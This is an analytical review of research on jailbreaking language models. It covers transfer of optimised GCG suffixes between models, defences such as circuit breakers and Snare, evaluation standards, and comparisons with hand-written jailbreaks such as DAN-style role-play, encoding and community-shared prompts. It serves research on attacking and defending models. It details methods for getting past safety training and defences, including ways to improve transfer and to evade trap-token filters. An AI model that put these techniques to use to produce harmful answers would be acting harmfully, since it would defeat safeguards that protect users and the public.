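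Nearly all of these experiments used open-weight models with 2 to 13 billion parameters, many released in 2023 or 2024. Xu and colleagues also tested a newer model, Qwen3-8B, on which their method needed an average of 30 steps, compared with 49 for Jia and colleagues' method. With the model's step-by-step reasoning switched on, the figures were 79 and 92. These numbers compare the speed of two complete methods, so they don't show how closely loss and harm are related on that model. That relationship had already changed between Llama 2 and Gemma 2, as direct refusals were replaced by answers that began with the target opening but didn't go on to provide what was requested. Results from small models of that period are therefore weak evidence about the much larger commercial models of 2026.

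## Does a low loss on one model carry over to another?

### Why attackers need transfer

Companies often withhold the token probabilities of closed models, so an attacker usually minimises the loss on an open model (the *source model*) and hopes that the suffix also works on the closed one (the *receiving model*).

The search uses no information about the receiving model. Suppose a suffix has a total loss of 0.1 on the source model, which gives the target opening a probability of about 90%. On the receiving model, the loss for the same opening could be 0.1 or 15. The receiving model may split the suffix into different tokens, tend to start its answers differently, or stop after an opening that the source model would have continued. Transfer therefore depends on the two models responding similarly to the same odd text.

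### The results of 2023

To test transfer, Zou and colleagues optimised three universal suffixes on 25 requests each. They used two Vicuna models for two of the suffixes, and two Vicuna and two Guanaco models for the third. They then tried the suffixes on 388 requests. The table gives the success rates on five closed models of the time.

| Added to the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
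|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Instruction to start with "Sure, here's" | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| All three suffixes joined together | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
| Any of these four suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

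The last row contains the figures that people usually quote. It counts a request as a success if at least one of the four suffixes worked, so each request had up to four tries. On PaLM 2, Zou and colleagues also drew eight answers per prompt and counted a success if any of them complied, which allows up to 32 tries. No single suffix did better than 34.5% on GPT-4 or 36.1% on PaLM 2. (Their text also gives 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4, which don't match the table.)

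Zou and colleagues suggest that transfer to the GPT models worked well because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers. They also found that suffixes made on Llama models trained on Claude's answers had a higher average success rate on closed models than suffixes made on their other source models. The choice of source model evidently matters, but we can't tell from an average over several closed models whether resembling a particular one helps.

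### When the loss falls and transfer gets worse

Zou and colleagues also tracked the loss and the transfer rate while searching for a suffix on four models. In the first half of the search, the loss fell steeply and success on the closed models rose, but that success declined in the second half as the loss levelled off. The suffix that transferred best was therefore not the one with the lowest loss, and they note that stopping earlier would sometimes have given better results.

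They interpret the decline as a sign of possible *overfitting*. The term usually means that a model has adapted to accidental features of its training data and does worse on new data. Here, the suffix adapts to peculiarities of the source models. Early in the search, many changes may make almost any model more likely to comply. Once the search has used these up, it can lower the loss further only by exploiting responses specific to the source models. A swap that lowers the loss this way can make the suffix less effective on other models, and GCG will still keep it because the loss covers only the source models.

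This explanation is plausible, but the curve comes from a single run, and GCG's results vary a lot between runs, so the decline could be partly chance.

### Failures on open models

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested transfer on 13 open models in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*. They took combinations of source models from Zou and colleagues' paper and made three suffixes with each combination. They measured a suffix's effect as the success rate with it minus the success rate without it.

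Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4, and they caution that OpenAI may have since patched its models. On the open models, the results depended mainly on safety training. Llama 2, Gemma and Starling had learned from comparisons of better and worse answers, and suffixes transferred very poorly to all three families. The average effect was zero on Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and one version of Starling. Some models that had learned only from example answers, such as Guanaco 7B, were much easier to attack, though OpenChat 3.5 also resisted. Unfamiliar requests can't explain the failures, because the researchers tested the suffixes on the same requests they had used to optimise them.

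Using the resistant models as sources did not help. Suffixes made on Llama 2 7B failed on Llama 2 13B, and vice versa. But these suffixes often failed on their own source model too. Those made on Llama 2 13B raised the success rate on that model by only 4 percentage points on average. This is better evidence that GCG often fails to find working suffixes on such models than that working suffixes don't transfer. Meade and colleagues say that transferable suffixes may exist but are hard to find reliably.

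### Unnecessary demands in the loss

Yang, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Guiding not Forcing* (2025) that the loss itself makes transfer harder. They used a slightly improved version of GCG to optimise suffixes on Llama 3 8B with 20 requests, then tested them on a benchmark of 200. The average success rate on seven other models over three runs was 18.4%, or 20.5% when the source was Llama 2 7B. Even Vicuna, which has had only light safety training, complied with fewer than one request in five.

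Suffixes sometimes succeeded more often on another model than on their source model. Those from Llama 3 succeeded on 46.8% of requests to GPT-3.5 but only 31.5% of requests to Llama 3 itself. Transfer rates therefore depend heavily on how vulnerable the receiving model is.

Yang and colleagues identify two "superfluous constraints" in the target-opening loss. One is the demand for a particular opening, which, as noted earlier, raises the loss even if the model would comply in other words. They define the cost of this demand as the loss on the target opening minus the loss on the opening that the model actually uses when it complies:

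cost = −log p(target opening | x) + log p(actual opening | x).

If the target opening has a probability of 0.01 and the model's actual opening has a probability of 0.5, the target's loss is 3.9 higher. In an experiment on Llama 3, GCG's loss stayed well above 0.24 even after the model had started to comply. The beginnings of the model's own answers to harmless requests have losses of 0.04 to 0.24.

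The last tokens of the target opening impose the other constraint. One model may put two line breaks before "Step 1" where another puts one, or print the words in bold. These differences don't matter to the attacker, but the loss penalises any departure from the target. The search can therefore end up optimising for the source model's formatting, which doesn't help make another model comply.

Their method, GJO, adds an instruction to the prompt on how the model should begin its answer, and computes the loss on only the first few target tokens. They also tested each change separately. The table shows the average success rate on the other models.

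| Method | Optimised on Llama 3 | Optimised on Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 18.4% | 20.5% |
| Fewer target tokens only | 14.1% | 18.6% |
| Opening stated in the prompt only | 44.8% | 49.3% |
| Both changes (GJO) | 50.3% | 49.9% |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from stating the opening in the prompt. Counting fewer tokens did not help by itself and added at most a few points when combined with that change. The receiving model also sees the instruction, so the gain does not come only from a better search on the source model. In Zou and colleagues' tests, however, a similar instruction achieved little on its own. GJO also remained weak against the more resistant models, with success rates of 13.5% on GPT-4 and 10.7% on Gemma when the source was Llama 3.

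### Are GCG suffixes "inherently" transferable?

*Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, a 2024 workshop paper, seems to claim the opposite. Its abstract reports that a GCG suffix is "inherently universal and transferable", even if the search used only one model and one request. The paper is by Huang, Shah and colleagues, not the Huang and colleagues whose test with 392 responses per request was described earlier.

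On each source model, they made one suffix for each of 50 requests and tried every suffix on all 50. For each pair of source and receiving models, they reported the suffix that worked on the most requests. Yang and colleagues optimised each suffix on 20 requests together and averaged the results of three runs. The table compares the two for suffixes made on Llama 3, using figures from the longer version of the paper, *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* (2025).

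| Receiving model | Yang and colleagues: average of three runs | Huang and colleagues: best of 50 suffixes |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 17.8% | 94% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.8% | 50% |
| GPT-4 | 5.8% | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 2.2% | 0% |

The two studies used different requests and judges, but both found almost no transfer to GPT-4 or Llama 2. Their results differ most on Vicuna, where choosing the best of 50 suffixes makes a large difference.

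Luck could explain some of this difference, but not a score of 94%. If all 50 suffixes had a true success rate of 10%, the best one would be expected to score about 20% on a test of 50 requests. Some suffixes must therefore be much better than others. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) also found large differences among more than 1,000 suffixes, each made for one request to Gemma 2. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests tested, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

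Huang and colleagues also tested the selected suffixes on 50 new requests. Plain GCG suffixes from Llama 3 succeeded on 20% of requests to GPT-3.5, 2% to GPT-4o and none to GPT-4. Trying all 50 suffixes on every request raised the rate to 70% on GPT-3.5 but left it at 2% on GPT-4o. The longer paper reports that under 10% of suffixes are universal and transferable, which fits Yang and colleagues' results better than the word "inherently" does.

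The loss gives little help in finding these rare suffixes. On the source model, a suffix made for a different request worked better on average than the one made for the request being tested. Huang and colleagues suggest that the searches end far from the best possible suffix and that the target-opening loss may lead them to poor solutions. Repeated runs for the same request also produced suffixes of very different quality.

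The researchers think that the strong suffixes switch off the model's tendency to refuse, rather than just forcing a compliant opening. Their experiments on Gemma 2 support this. Many suffixes increased the success rate even when the researchers had already started the answer with a compliant opening, so those suffixes must have affected the text that followed the opening.

Huang and colleagues therefore added a second term to the loss. Earlier work had found a pattern of internal activity that is strong when a model is about to refuse, and the new term penalises that pattern:

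loss = (1 − β) × target-opening loss + β × refusal activity,

where β sets how much the second term counts. They also took the target opening from what the model wrote when they suppressed the refusal pattern directly. With GCG's search on Llama 3, the success rate on the source model rose from 2% to 58%. On new requests, a single suffix succeeded on 86% of those sent to GPT-3.5, 30% to GPT-4 and 22% to GPT-4o. They also report 76% on GPT-4o, but that search started from a hand-written prompt.

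### Many short searches or one long one

If suffixes vary so much, an attacker may do better to make several and choose among them. In *Breadth Beats Depth*, Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) divided the steps of one long search among ten short ones, continued the four most promising, and then picked a final suffix. Their method, BOSS, uses only the source model for all of these choices.

BOSS considers the average loss over the training requests, the average over the harder half of them, and the number of requests on which the loss is below a threshold. Suppose one suffix has losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 4.0 on four requests, and another has a loss of 1.1 on each. The first has a slightly lower average (1.08 against 1.10), but if the model complies whenever the loss is below 1.5, the first suffix works on three requests and the second on all four.

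The experiments used Llama 2 7B as the source model and seven others as receiving models. Each cell gives the success rate on the source model, then the average across the receiving models.

| Search | GCG | Jia and colleagues | GJO |
|---|---|---|---|
| One long search | 43.7% / 52.5% | 29.8% / 52.7% | 64.3% / 59.1% |
| Short searches, final choice by average loss | 55.0% / 57.0% | 51.8% / 57.9% | 76.8% / 64.1% |
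| Short searches, final choice by all three measures | 78.7% / 69.7% | 66.8% / 69.3% | 82.7% / 71.6% |

The last two rows differ only in how the researchers chose the final suffix. Choosing by average loss lowered the transfer rate to the other models by 7 to 13 percentage points, so the suffix with the lowest average loss was usually not the one that transferred best. It was not the best on the source model either, which means overfitting to that model can't be the whole explanation. Part of the problem is that a suffix can have a low average loss and still fail on a few requests. Xiao and colleagues don't report the loss of each suffix beside its transfer rate, so the strength of the overall relationship between loss and transfer is unknown.

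Their transfer rates are also higher than earlier ones because the prompt asks every model to start with the target opening. GCG suffixes from Llama 2 succeeded on 73.8% of requests to Vicuna in this study, compared with 18.7% in Yang and colleagues' study, which used the same benchmark and judge. BOSS produced similar gains in a second experiment, with Yi 1.5 as the source. According to a note in the paper, the margins of error for that experiment are placeholders, so its results are provisional.

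### Transfer to models of 2025 and 2026

*LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026) reports that GCG suffixes succeeded on 31% of requests to GPT-4.1 but on none to GPT-5. Every other earlier attack in the comparison also scored zero on GPT-5, including several that produce readable prompts, while the paper's own method reached 18.7%. GCG's failure on GPT-5 may therefore reflect the model's general resistance more than any special weakness of optimised suffixes.

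Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, studied prompt injection against models that can use tools such as email. They counted an attack as successful only if the model carried out the attacker's instruction, for example by sending a particular message. They optimised the attacks on Qwen3-4B, either for a single task or for many tasks at once. They tested transfer only on tasks where the attack had worked at least sometimes on that model.

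| Model | Optimised for one task | Optimised for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

The attacks kept about half their effect on larger Qwen models but had almost none on most models from other companies. Attacks made for a single task worked better on the source model than those made for many tasks, but worse on the other Qwen models. This is consistent with a single-task search fitting the source model too closely. These results are only indirect evidence about jailbreaks, because models do not normally refuse to send an email.

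Other recent papers report more transfer, mostly to older or smaller models. Xu and colleagues optimised a suffix on Vicuna and reached a success rate of 82% on GPT-3.5, but their rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini Flash models were low. In Xiao and colleagues' study, plain GCG suffixes reached 44.8% on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite when the prompt stated the opening. *SALSA* (2026) uses a model trained on existing suffixes to write new ones, and reports transfer to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. A competing generator's success on GPT-4o depended strongly on which source models its training suffixes came from.

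The main exception is *SlotGCG* (2026), which inserts the optimised tokens at chosen positions in the request instead of adding them all at the end. It reports strong transfer from Vicuna to several closed models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, with success rates it describes as comparable to or higher than those of the original GCG suffixes. The original rates ranged from about 2% to 87% depending on the model, so this comparison gives little indication of how high *SlotGCG*'s rates were. Its transfer test did not include GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest closed models in the other studies, on which transferred GCG attacks have almost always failed.

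## What it means when the loss or the success rate will not move

### Why an attack can fail

An attack on a safety-trained model can fail for three reasons. There may be no suffix of the allowed length that would make the model comply. Such a suffix may exist, but the search did not find it. Or the search may have reached a low loss that does not lead to harmful answers on that model.

The model is robust only if no effective suffix exists, because then a more skilful attacker working under the same limits would fail too. If one does exist, somebody with a better search or a better loss can exploit it. The success rate alone can't show whether there is no such suffix or the attack failed to find it. If the judge is accurate, the rate is only a lower bound on the share of requests on which the model is vulnerable.

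Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that defenders have a harder task than attackers. One working attack is enough to show that a defence fails, but its developers have to show that no attack can succeed, which is hard because nobody can check every suffix.

Researchers can, however, test the other two explanations, a weak search and an unsuitable loss. To test the search, they can run it on problems known to have solutions, as Carlini and colleagues did with GPT-2. If it fails on these, its failure on forbidden requests is little evidence that no working prompt exists. To test the loss, they can keep the same search and minimise a different loss. If the success rate then rises, the original loss was at least part of the problem.

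A working suffix from another source can also help show whether the search or the loss is at fault. Suppose a search ends at a target-opening loss of 4.0 and the model still refuses, but another method finds a suffix of the same length that works. If the working suffix has a loss of 1.5, the search failed to find a suffix that was better by its own measure. If the working suffix has a loss of 6.0, the search would have rejected it even after testing it, so the loss was at fault.

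If an attack still fails after all these checks, robustness becomes more plausible, but the checks cannot prove it.

### One defended model, two losses

Geisler and colleagues kept the search the same and changed the loss when attacking a version of Llama 3 8B with *circuit breakers*, a defence that further trains a model to withstand harmful requests. The table gives GCG's success rates on 200 requests when minimising the target-opening loss and when optimising the judge's score of whole answers.

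| Model | Target-opening loss | Judged harm |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 2% | 23% |

If the judge was right, effective suffixes of the same length existed for at least 23% of the requests to the defended model, although a test using only the target-opening loss would have suggested that the model was almost immune. The defence still helped, since the stronger attack succeeded on 73% of requests without it. For the 77% of requests where that attack failed against the defended model, all three explanations remain possible.

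The paper's abstract compares the 2% with 50%, but the two figures cover different sets of requests. To reach 50%, Geisler and colleagues started the search with a better response, a harmful answer they had already obtained from the undefended model. They also counted only requests on which they had already jailbroken that model. If those were the 73% in the table, half of them would be about 36% of all requests.

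The standard opening was part of the problem. With openings chosen by AdvPrefix, attacks using the target-opening loss reached a 14% success rate on the defended model, apparently on a smaller set of 50 requests. The figures also depend on the judge. Geisler and colleagues note that the defended model often began to stutter late in its answers, so some of the answers the judge accepted may have been of little use.

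### Hidden gradients

Research on image classifiers had already shown that a defence can make the gradient useless, so that a search following it fails even though images that fool the classifier still exist. Athalye and colleagues call this *obfuscated gradients*. They examined nine defences from a 2018 conference and found that seven relied on it. They defeated six of these completely and one partially, within the limits on the attacker that each defence's developers had set.

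One of the defences, thermometer encoding, converts the brightness of each pixel into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. A slight change in brightness usually leaves the row unchanged, so an attacker can't tell from the gradient whether to make the pixel brighter or darker. The classifier still had 50% accuracy under the developers' attack. Athalye and colleagues calculated the gradient as if the encoding changed smoothly with brightness, and their attack reduced accuracy to zero.

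The developers had also combined this encoding with adversarial training, in which a classifier learns from attacked images, and reported an accuracy of 80% under attack. Athalye and colleagues reduced it to 30%, below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieved without the encoding, so adding the encoding had made the classifier less robust.

Another defence resized and padded each image at random. Its developers had said that an attack accounting for many of the random choices was "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack and reduced accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

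They list five signs that an attack is failing because of a poor search:

- A single step along the gradient works better than many steps.
- An attack that doesn't use the gradient works better than one that does.
- Random sampling finds successes that the gradient-based attack misses.
- Allowing larger changes to the image doesn't raise the success rate.
- Even unlimited changes don't raise the success rate to 100%.

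A defence that shows none of these signs isn't necessarily sound. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue that the list, which researchers had come to treat as a sufficient test, misses some defences that hide their gradients.

For language models, the closest equivalent to a larger change to an image is a longer suffix. In Zhu and colleagues' tests with the standard opening, a longer suffix hardly changed GCG's success rate on the newer models, even though the final losses were lower and so the search was making progress. A success rate that does not rise can therefore come from a bad loss as well as from a bad search. A bad loss is less of a problem with image classifiers, because the loss on a wrong label is usually close to what the attacker wants.

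### Snare, a defence that reshapes the loss

*Snare* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026), unlike most of those image defences, is designed to mislead a search. It chooses a hundred "trap" suffixes that are rare in ordinary text, then trains a small add-on to the model that draws suffix searches towards them. The add-on changes both the loss and its gradient so that trap tokens look like good choices. It also makes the model respond to trap suffixes with text that is neither a refusal nor harmful. A search should then either settle on a harmless suffix or succeed with one that contains trap tokens, which the model's operator can recognise.

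On the three models tested, the loss fell further from its starting value during GCG searches with Snare than without it, yet far fewer attacks succeeded. A falling loss on a model with Snare may only mean that the search is approaching a trap. Attacks that stop once the model no longer refuses can also easily stop at a false success. AutoDAN, for example, did so in 100% of cases on Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B, and in 96% on Vicuna 13B, accepting suffixes that produced no harmful answer.

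Du and colleagues report that Snare reduced the average success rate of five attacks from 53% to 1%, but they count a jailbreak as successful only if the suffix contains no trap tokens. The table gives the number of harmful answers per 300 attempts (100 requests on each of three models), calculated from their results.

| Attack | No defence | With Snare | With Snare, no trap tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
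| GCG | 106 | 9 | 5 |
| GCG variant with a smaller helper model | 91 | 5 | 4 |
| AutoDAN | 139 | 4 | 1 |
| JSAA, which does not use the gradient | 256 | 15 | 5 |
| Yang and colleagues' method | 208 | 91 | 0 |
| All five | 800 | 124 | 15 |

When every harmful answer is counted, the success rate fell from 53% to about 8%, but Yang and colleagues' method still obtained harmful answers in 30% of attempts. Suffixes that work against the defended models therefore exist, and Snare's protection against them depends on the operator detecting the trap tokens and blocking the prompt.

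Such a filter could also block ordinary users. Du and colleagues propose setting its threshold from the trap-token scores of ordinary instructions, for example at the 80th percentile. In principle, that threshold could flag up to a fifth of ordinary prompts.

They also tested attackers who adapt to the defence, but only with GCG on Qwen. In one test, the attacker knew between 20% and 100% of the traps and avoided them. In another, the attacker knew all of them and could run the search for up to 4,000 steps. GCG never succeeded. The first test covered only 25 requests, so the true success rate could still be as high as about 11%. GCG was also a weak choice because, without any defence, it succeeded on only 28% of requests to Qwen, compared with 94% for JSAA. The obvious adaptive attack would have been Yang and colleagues' method with the traps excluded, because all of its 91 successes contained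 trap tokens.

None of the five attacks optimised a judge's score of whole answers. That is a serious gap, because Snare works by weakening the link between the target-opening loss and harm, and an attack that optimises judged harm depends less on that link. Such an attack had already succeeded against the model with circuit breakers, where optimising the ordinary loss had failed. It might fail against Snare too, but Du and colleagues don't test it. They say their defence does not cover attacks that don't use an iterative search or that rely only on the meaning of the prompt.

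The best evidence that Snare does more than mislead searches comes from suffixes made on the undefended models. These had never encountered the altered loss, yet their success rate fell to zero on the defended versions. If Snare had only hidden the gradient, many of them should still have worked. The undefended results are also a warning about GCG as a test of robustness. On Llama 3 8B, it succeeded on 7% of requests while JSAA succeeded on 85%, which resembles one of the five signs of a poor search. (JSAA also used much longer suffixes than GCG usually does, so the comparison isn't even.)

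### What a robustness claim should include

Athalye and colleagues recommend stating what the attacker knows and may change, then making a specific claim that others can test. For a language model, the claim might be that an attacker with full access to the weights and 20 changeable tokens can obtain harmful answers to no more than 5% of a given set of requests. They advise against counting a slower attack as a gain in robustness. A model that takes ten seconds to break is as vulnerable as one that takes one second. The final test should be an *adaptive* attack, designed after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of it.

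They also suggest running several attacks and counting the best result for each image. Suppose two attacks on a language model each succeed on 20% of requests. If the attacks succeed on different requests, the model is vulnerable on 40% of requests, which neither success rate shows alone.

*Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that such standards are much harder to meet for language models than for image classifiers. A wrong label is easy to recognise, but "harmful" has no formal definition, so researchers rely on judge models, which make mistakes. A defence that filters answers much as the judge grades them can score nearly perfectly and still let through everything the judge misses. A defence can also look safe by refusing every request, so a test has to measure whether the model remains useful.

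Another difficulty is that researchers usually allow attackers only small changes to an image but set no similar limit for prompts, so some attacks are trivial. For instance, asking a model to repeat harmful text that the prompt already contains reveals no new weakness. Rando and colleagues add that developers update closed models without announcing it, so others may be unable to repeat a test.

Rando and colleagues object mainly to the search. Measuring a model's robustness requires finding its worst case, but they describe automatic search over tokens as extremely inefficient and close to random. They conclude that nobody can formally quantify the security that existing defences provide. Their description of the search is somewhat too strong for GCG, which did worse when Geisler and colleagues replaced its gradient-based proposals with random ones. But GCG also misses many suffixes that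 work, so the conclusion about defences holds even if the search is much better than random.

Adaptive tests can still expose false claims. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) used automated and human attacks to break 12 well-known defences fully or substantially. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) notes that earlier researchers had overturned more than 50 published defences with adaptive attacks, but predicts that independent checks will be rarer for language models, because the models are expensive to run and current attacks are inefficient. The 12 broken defences show that some researchers will pay for such checks, and stronger automatic searches, such as those AI agents wrote in *Claudini*, could make them less expensive.

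## Comparison with hand-written jailbreaks

### Why hand-written prompts work

A person can write a jailbreak without weights, gradients or a loss, but needs some idea of what might make a model comply. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two explanations of why safety training fails and used them to design attacks on commercial chatbots.

*Competing objectives* arise because developers train a model to continue text plausibly and follow instructions, as well as to refuse harmful requests. A prompt can bring these aims into conflict, for example by telling the model to begin its answer with a cheerful sentence. The instruction looks harmless, so the model tends to follow it, and a refusal is unlikely to come after such a sentence. The target opening used in loss-minimising attacks is based on this hand-written technique. A related kind of prompt forbids the words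 that refusals usually contain. Role-play prompts, such as the widely shared "DAN" (short for "do anything now"), give the model detailed instructions for playing a character who has no rules.

*Mismatched generalisation* arises because a model's first round of training covers far more kinds of text than its safety training. The model may therefore understand a request in a form it never learned to refuse. Jailbreak writers exploit this by encoding or translating the request, disguising sensitive words, or asking for an unusual output format.

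Wei and colleagues tested 30 prompt designs, including a few controls, through ordinary chat access. They labelled the answers by hand and counted an attack as successful if the model gave an on-topic answer, whatever its quality. The table shows some results for 32 requests based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety tests.

| Attack | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 0% |
| Asking for a compliant opening | 22% | 0% |
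| Forbidding the words of a refusal | 25% | 16% |
| Encoding the request and the answer | 34% | 38% |
| Most successful role-play prompt | 75% | 0% |
| Largest combination of techniques | 94% | 81% |
| At least one of 28 attacks | 100% | 100% |

The controls support the first explanation. When Wei and colleagues asked GPT-4 to begin with "Hello!" instead of a compliant opening, the attack's success rate fell from 22% to 6%. When they reversed the rules about refusals in another attack, its success rate fell from 25% to zero. But they could not inspect how the companies had trained these models, so their evidence is indirect. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes the two explanations as a prominent hypothesis.

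Combining techniques made the largest difference. Wei and colleagues' largest combination also succeeded on 93% of 317 new requests with GPT-4 and 87% with Claude, so they had not just fitted it to the original 32 requests. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) starts from a similar idea, that techniques a model resists individually may work together because the combination is less like anything in its safety training.

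Success also depended heavily on the model. Every role-play prompt failed on Claude, which refused even a harmless request presented this way, probably because Anthropic had trained it against harmful role play. On the older GPT-3.5, the best role-play prompt succeeded on 97% of requests. Encoded requests succeeded on only 3%, mostly because the model could not read them, so a more capable model can be open to attacks that fail on a weaker one.

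### Prompts shared online

Wei and colleagues worked from a theory, whereas *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studied prompts written by other people. It draws on 15,140 prompts posted on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites and in public datasets between December 2022 and December 2023. Users of these platforms had marked 1,405 as jailbreaks.

Many of the jailbreaks were variants of one another. Shen and colleagues sorted them by similarity into 131 families, of which only 11 had nine or more members. In some of the large families, the user invents a character without restrictions, like DAN. In others, the user claims that the chatbot is in a special developer mode, places the conversation in a fictional world, or asks for two characters, one of whom always contradicts the other. The average jailbreak was 555 tokens long, compared with the 20 tokens that Zou and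 colleagues let GCG change.

Most of the writers seem to have been amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks, 79% posted only one. But 28 accounts kept working on them for more than 100 days, and the most active refined and shared 36 prompts over 250 days. Other users commented on whether a prompt worked. People copied successful prompts to other platforms and wrote variants of them, while most of the rest soon disappeared. This process is also a kind of search, in which many people propose changes and report the results.

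Shen and colleagues took five prompts from each large family and tried them on 390 questions, five times each. On GPT-3.5, the 55 prompts had an average success rate of 68.5%, and the best one reached 99.8%. However, GPT-3.5 also answered 41% of the questions without any jailbreak. The questions came from areas that OpenAI's usage policy restricted, including legal advice and political lobbying, and the model was often willing to help with these. Sometimes a jailbreak caused a refusal. In one case, GPT-3.5 wrote campaign emails when asked plainly but declined when a prompt had given it a character with a different purpose.

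Published prompts can also stop working. After OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, 71% of the tested prompts had success rates below 10%. Shen and colleagues then changed a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts, which raised their success rate from 47.7% to 85.7%. The new safeguard apparently depended on exact wording, so small edits could restore most of the lost effectiveness.

### What a writer learns from a failed attempt

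A search program can use the loss to check whether a change has helped, even if the model still refuses, while a human writer has only the model's answer to interpret.

A model's answer contains information that the target-opening loss leaves out. When Wei and colleagues disguised requests with a simple letter-substitution cipher, 62% of GPT-4's answers were neither refusals nor on-topic answers. A yes-or-no judge would return 0 for both these answers and refusals, but a person reading them can see that the model misunderstood the request and try an easier disguise. Similarly, when Zou and colleagues joined several GCG suffixes into one long string, GPT-4 often responded by asking for clarification. Their program couldn't use these replies because it had optimised the suffixes on other models.

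A writer can also replace a whole scenario at once, while GCG changes one token at a time. In the random-string test in *Claudini*, most people would probably have started by telling the model to repeat the target, but only GPT-5.5 found that shortcut. A half-written instruction may not lower the loss, so a search that evaluates each single-token change separately is unlikely to keep it.

### A short instruction against an optimised suffix

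Zou and colleagues' transfer test provides the simplest direct comparison. The instruction to start with "Sure, here's" succeeded on 5.7% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 13.1% of requests to GPT-4, far below the best single suffix for each model.

This shows that a search can find something more effective than asking for the target opening. It doesn't show that GCG outperforms human writers, because the instruction is only a few words long and nobody adapted it to the request or the model. Wei and colleagues used a more elaborate instruction to begin with a compliant opening, which succeeded on 22% of their requests to GPT-4 and was one of their weaker attacks.

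Wei and colleagues' stronger attacks had higher success rates than the GCG suffixes. On GPT-4, a single role-play prompt from a public website succeeded on 86% of their 317 new requests, whereas Zou and colleagues found that at least one of four suffixes worked on 46.9% of theirs. The two studies used different requests, but Wei and colleagues' were not obviously easier, since GPT-4 refused all 317 when asked plainly and answered 8% of Zou and colleagues' requests without any attack.

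The comparison is still unfair to GCG in one respect. People had written the role-play prompts for OpenAI's chatbots and could see whether they worked, but the GCG search received no feedback from GPT-4. The results therefore show that people with chat access could do better than a search without access to the model, but not what GCG could have done with GPT-4's weights.

### Fixed templates in HarmBench

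In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) compared 18 attack methods, including GCG and a set of hand-written jailbreaks, on 33 models. They used the same requests throughout and limited every answer to 512 tokens. The limit matters because they found that answer length could change an attack's measured success rate by up to 30%.

No attack worked well on every model. On models with strong safety training, such as Llama 2, GCG was more effective than every other method, including the hand-written prompts. It succeeded on 31.8% of requests to the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and 30.2% to the 13-billion-parameter version. This is the best evidence that optimised attacks succeed more often than hand-written ones, but three features of the comparison favoured GCG.

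For the hand-written attacks, Mazeika and colleagues inserted each request unchanged into a fixed set of templates like those Shen and colleagues had collected. Nobody revised the prompts in response to the answers. GCG, by contrast, used the model's gradients to optimise a new suffix for each request.

HarmBench also defines the success rate as the share of all test prompts that work, so for a set of templates it averages good and bad ones. This average can be misleading, because a human attacker would keep the best prompt and discard the others. In Wei and colleagues' tests, 28 attacks succeeded on about 32% of requests to GPT-4 on average, but the best one succeeded on 94%, and at least one worked on every request.

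Meta had trained Llama 2 over several rounds against attacks written by people. The hand-written templates were therefore the kind of attack the model had been trained most to resist, while its training had not included GCG attacks.

Mazeika and colleagues' own defence shows the same effect in reverse. They trained a model against suffixes that GCG kept updating during the training. For each suffix x and target opening t, the training minimised two terms:

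−log(1 − p(t | x)) and −log p(refusal | x).

The first falls as the target opening becomes less likely, and the second falls as a fixed refusal becomes more likely. The training therefore directly opposed the attacker's loss. As a result, GCG could no longer reach a low loss on this model, and its success rate was only 5.9%.

However, the training protected the model much less against attacks unlike GCG, particularly several in which another language model writes the prompts. A tester who looked only at the GCG loss would have overestimated the model's safety. Resistance to either kind of attack is weak evidence of resistance to the other.

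### Whether the answers are useful

Mazeika and colleagues count an attack as successful if the model's output is a clear attempt at the requested task, even if the result is wrong. Wei and colleagues don't grade the quality of answers either, although they report that those they saw often seemed informative and accurate.

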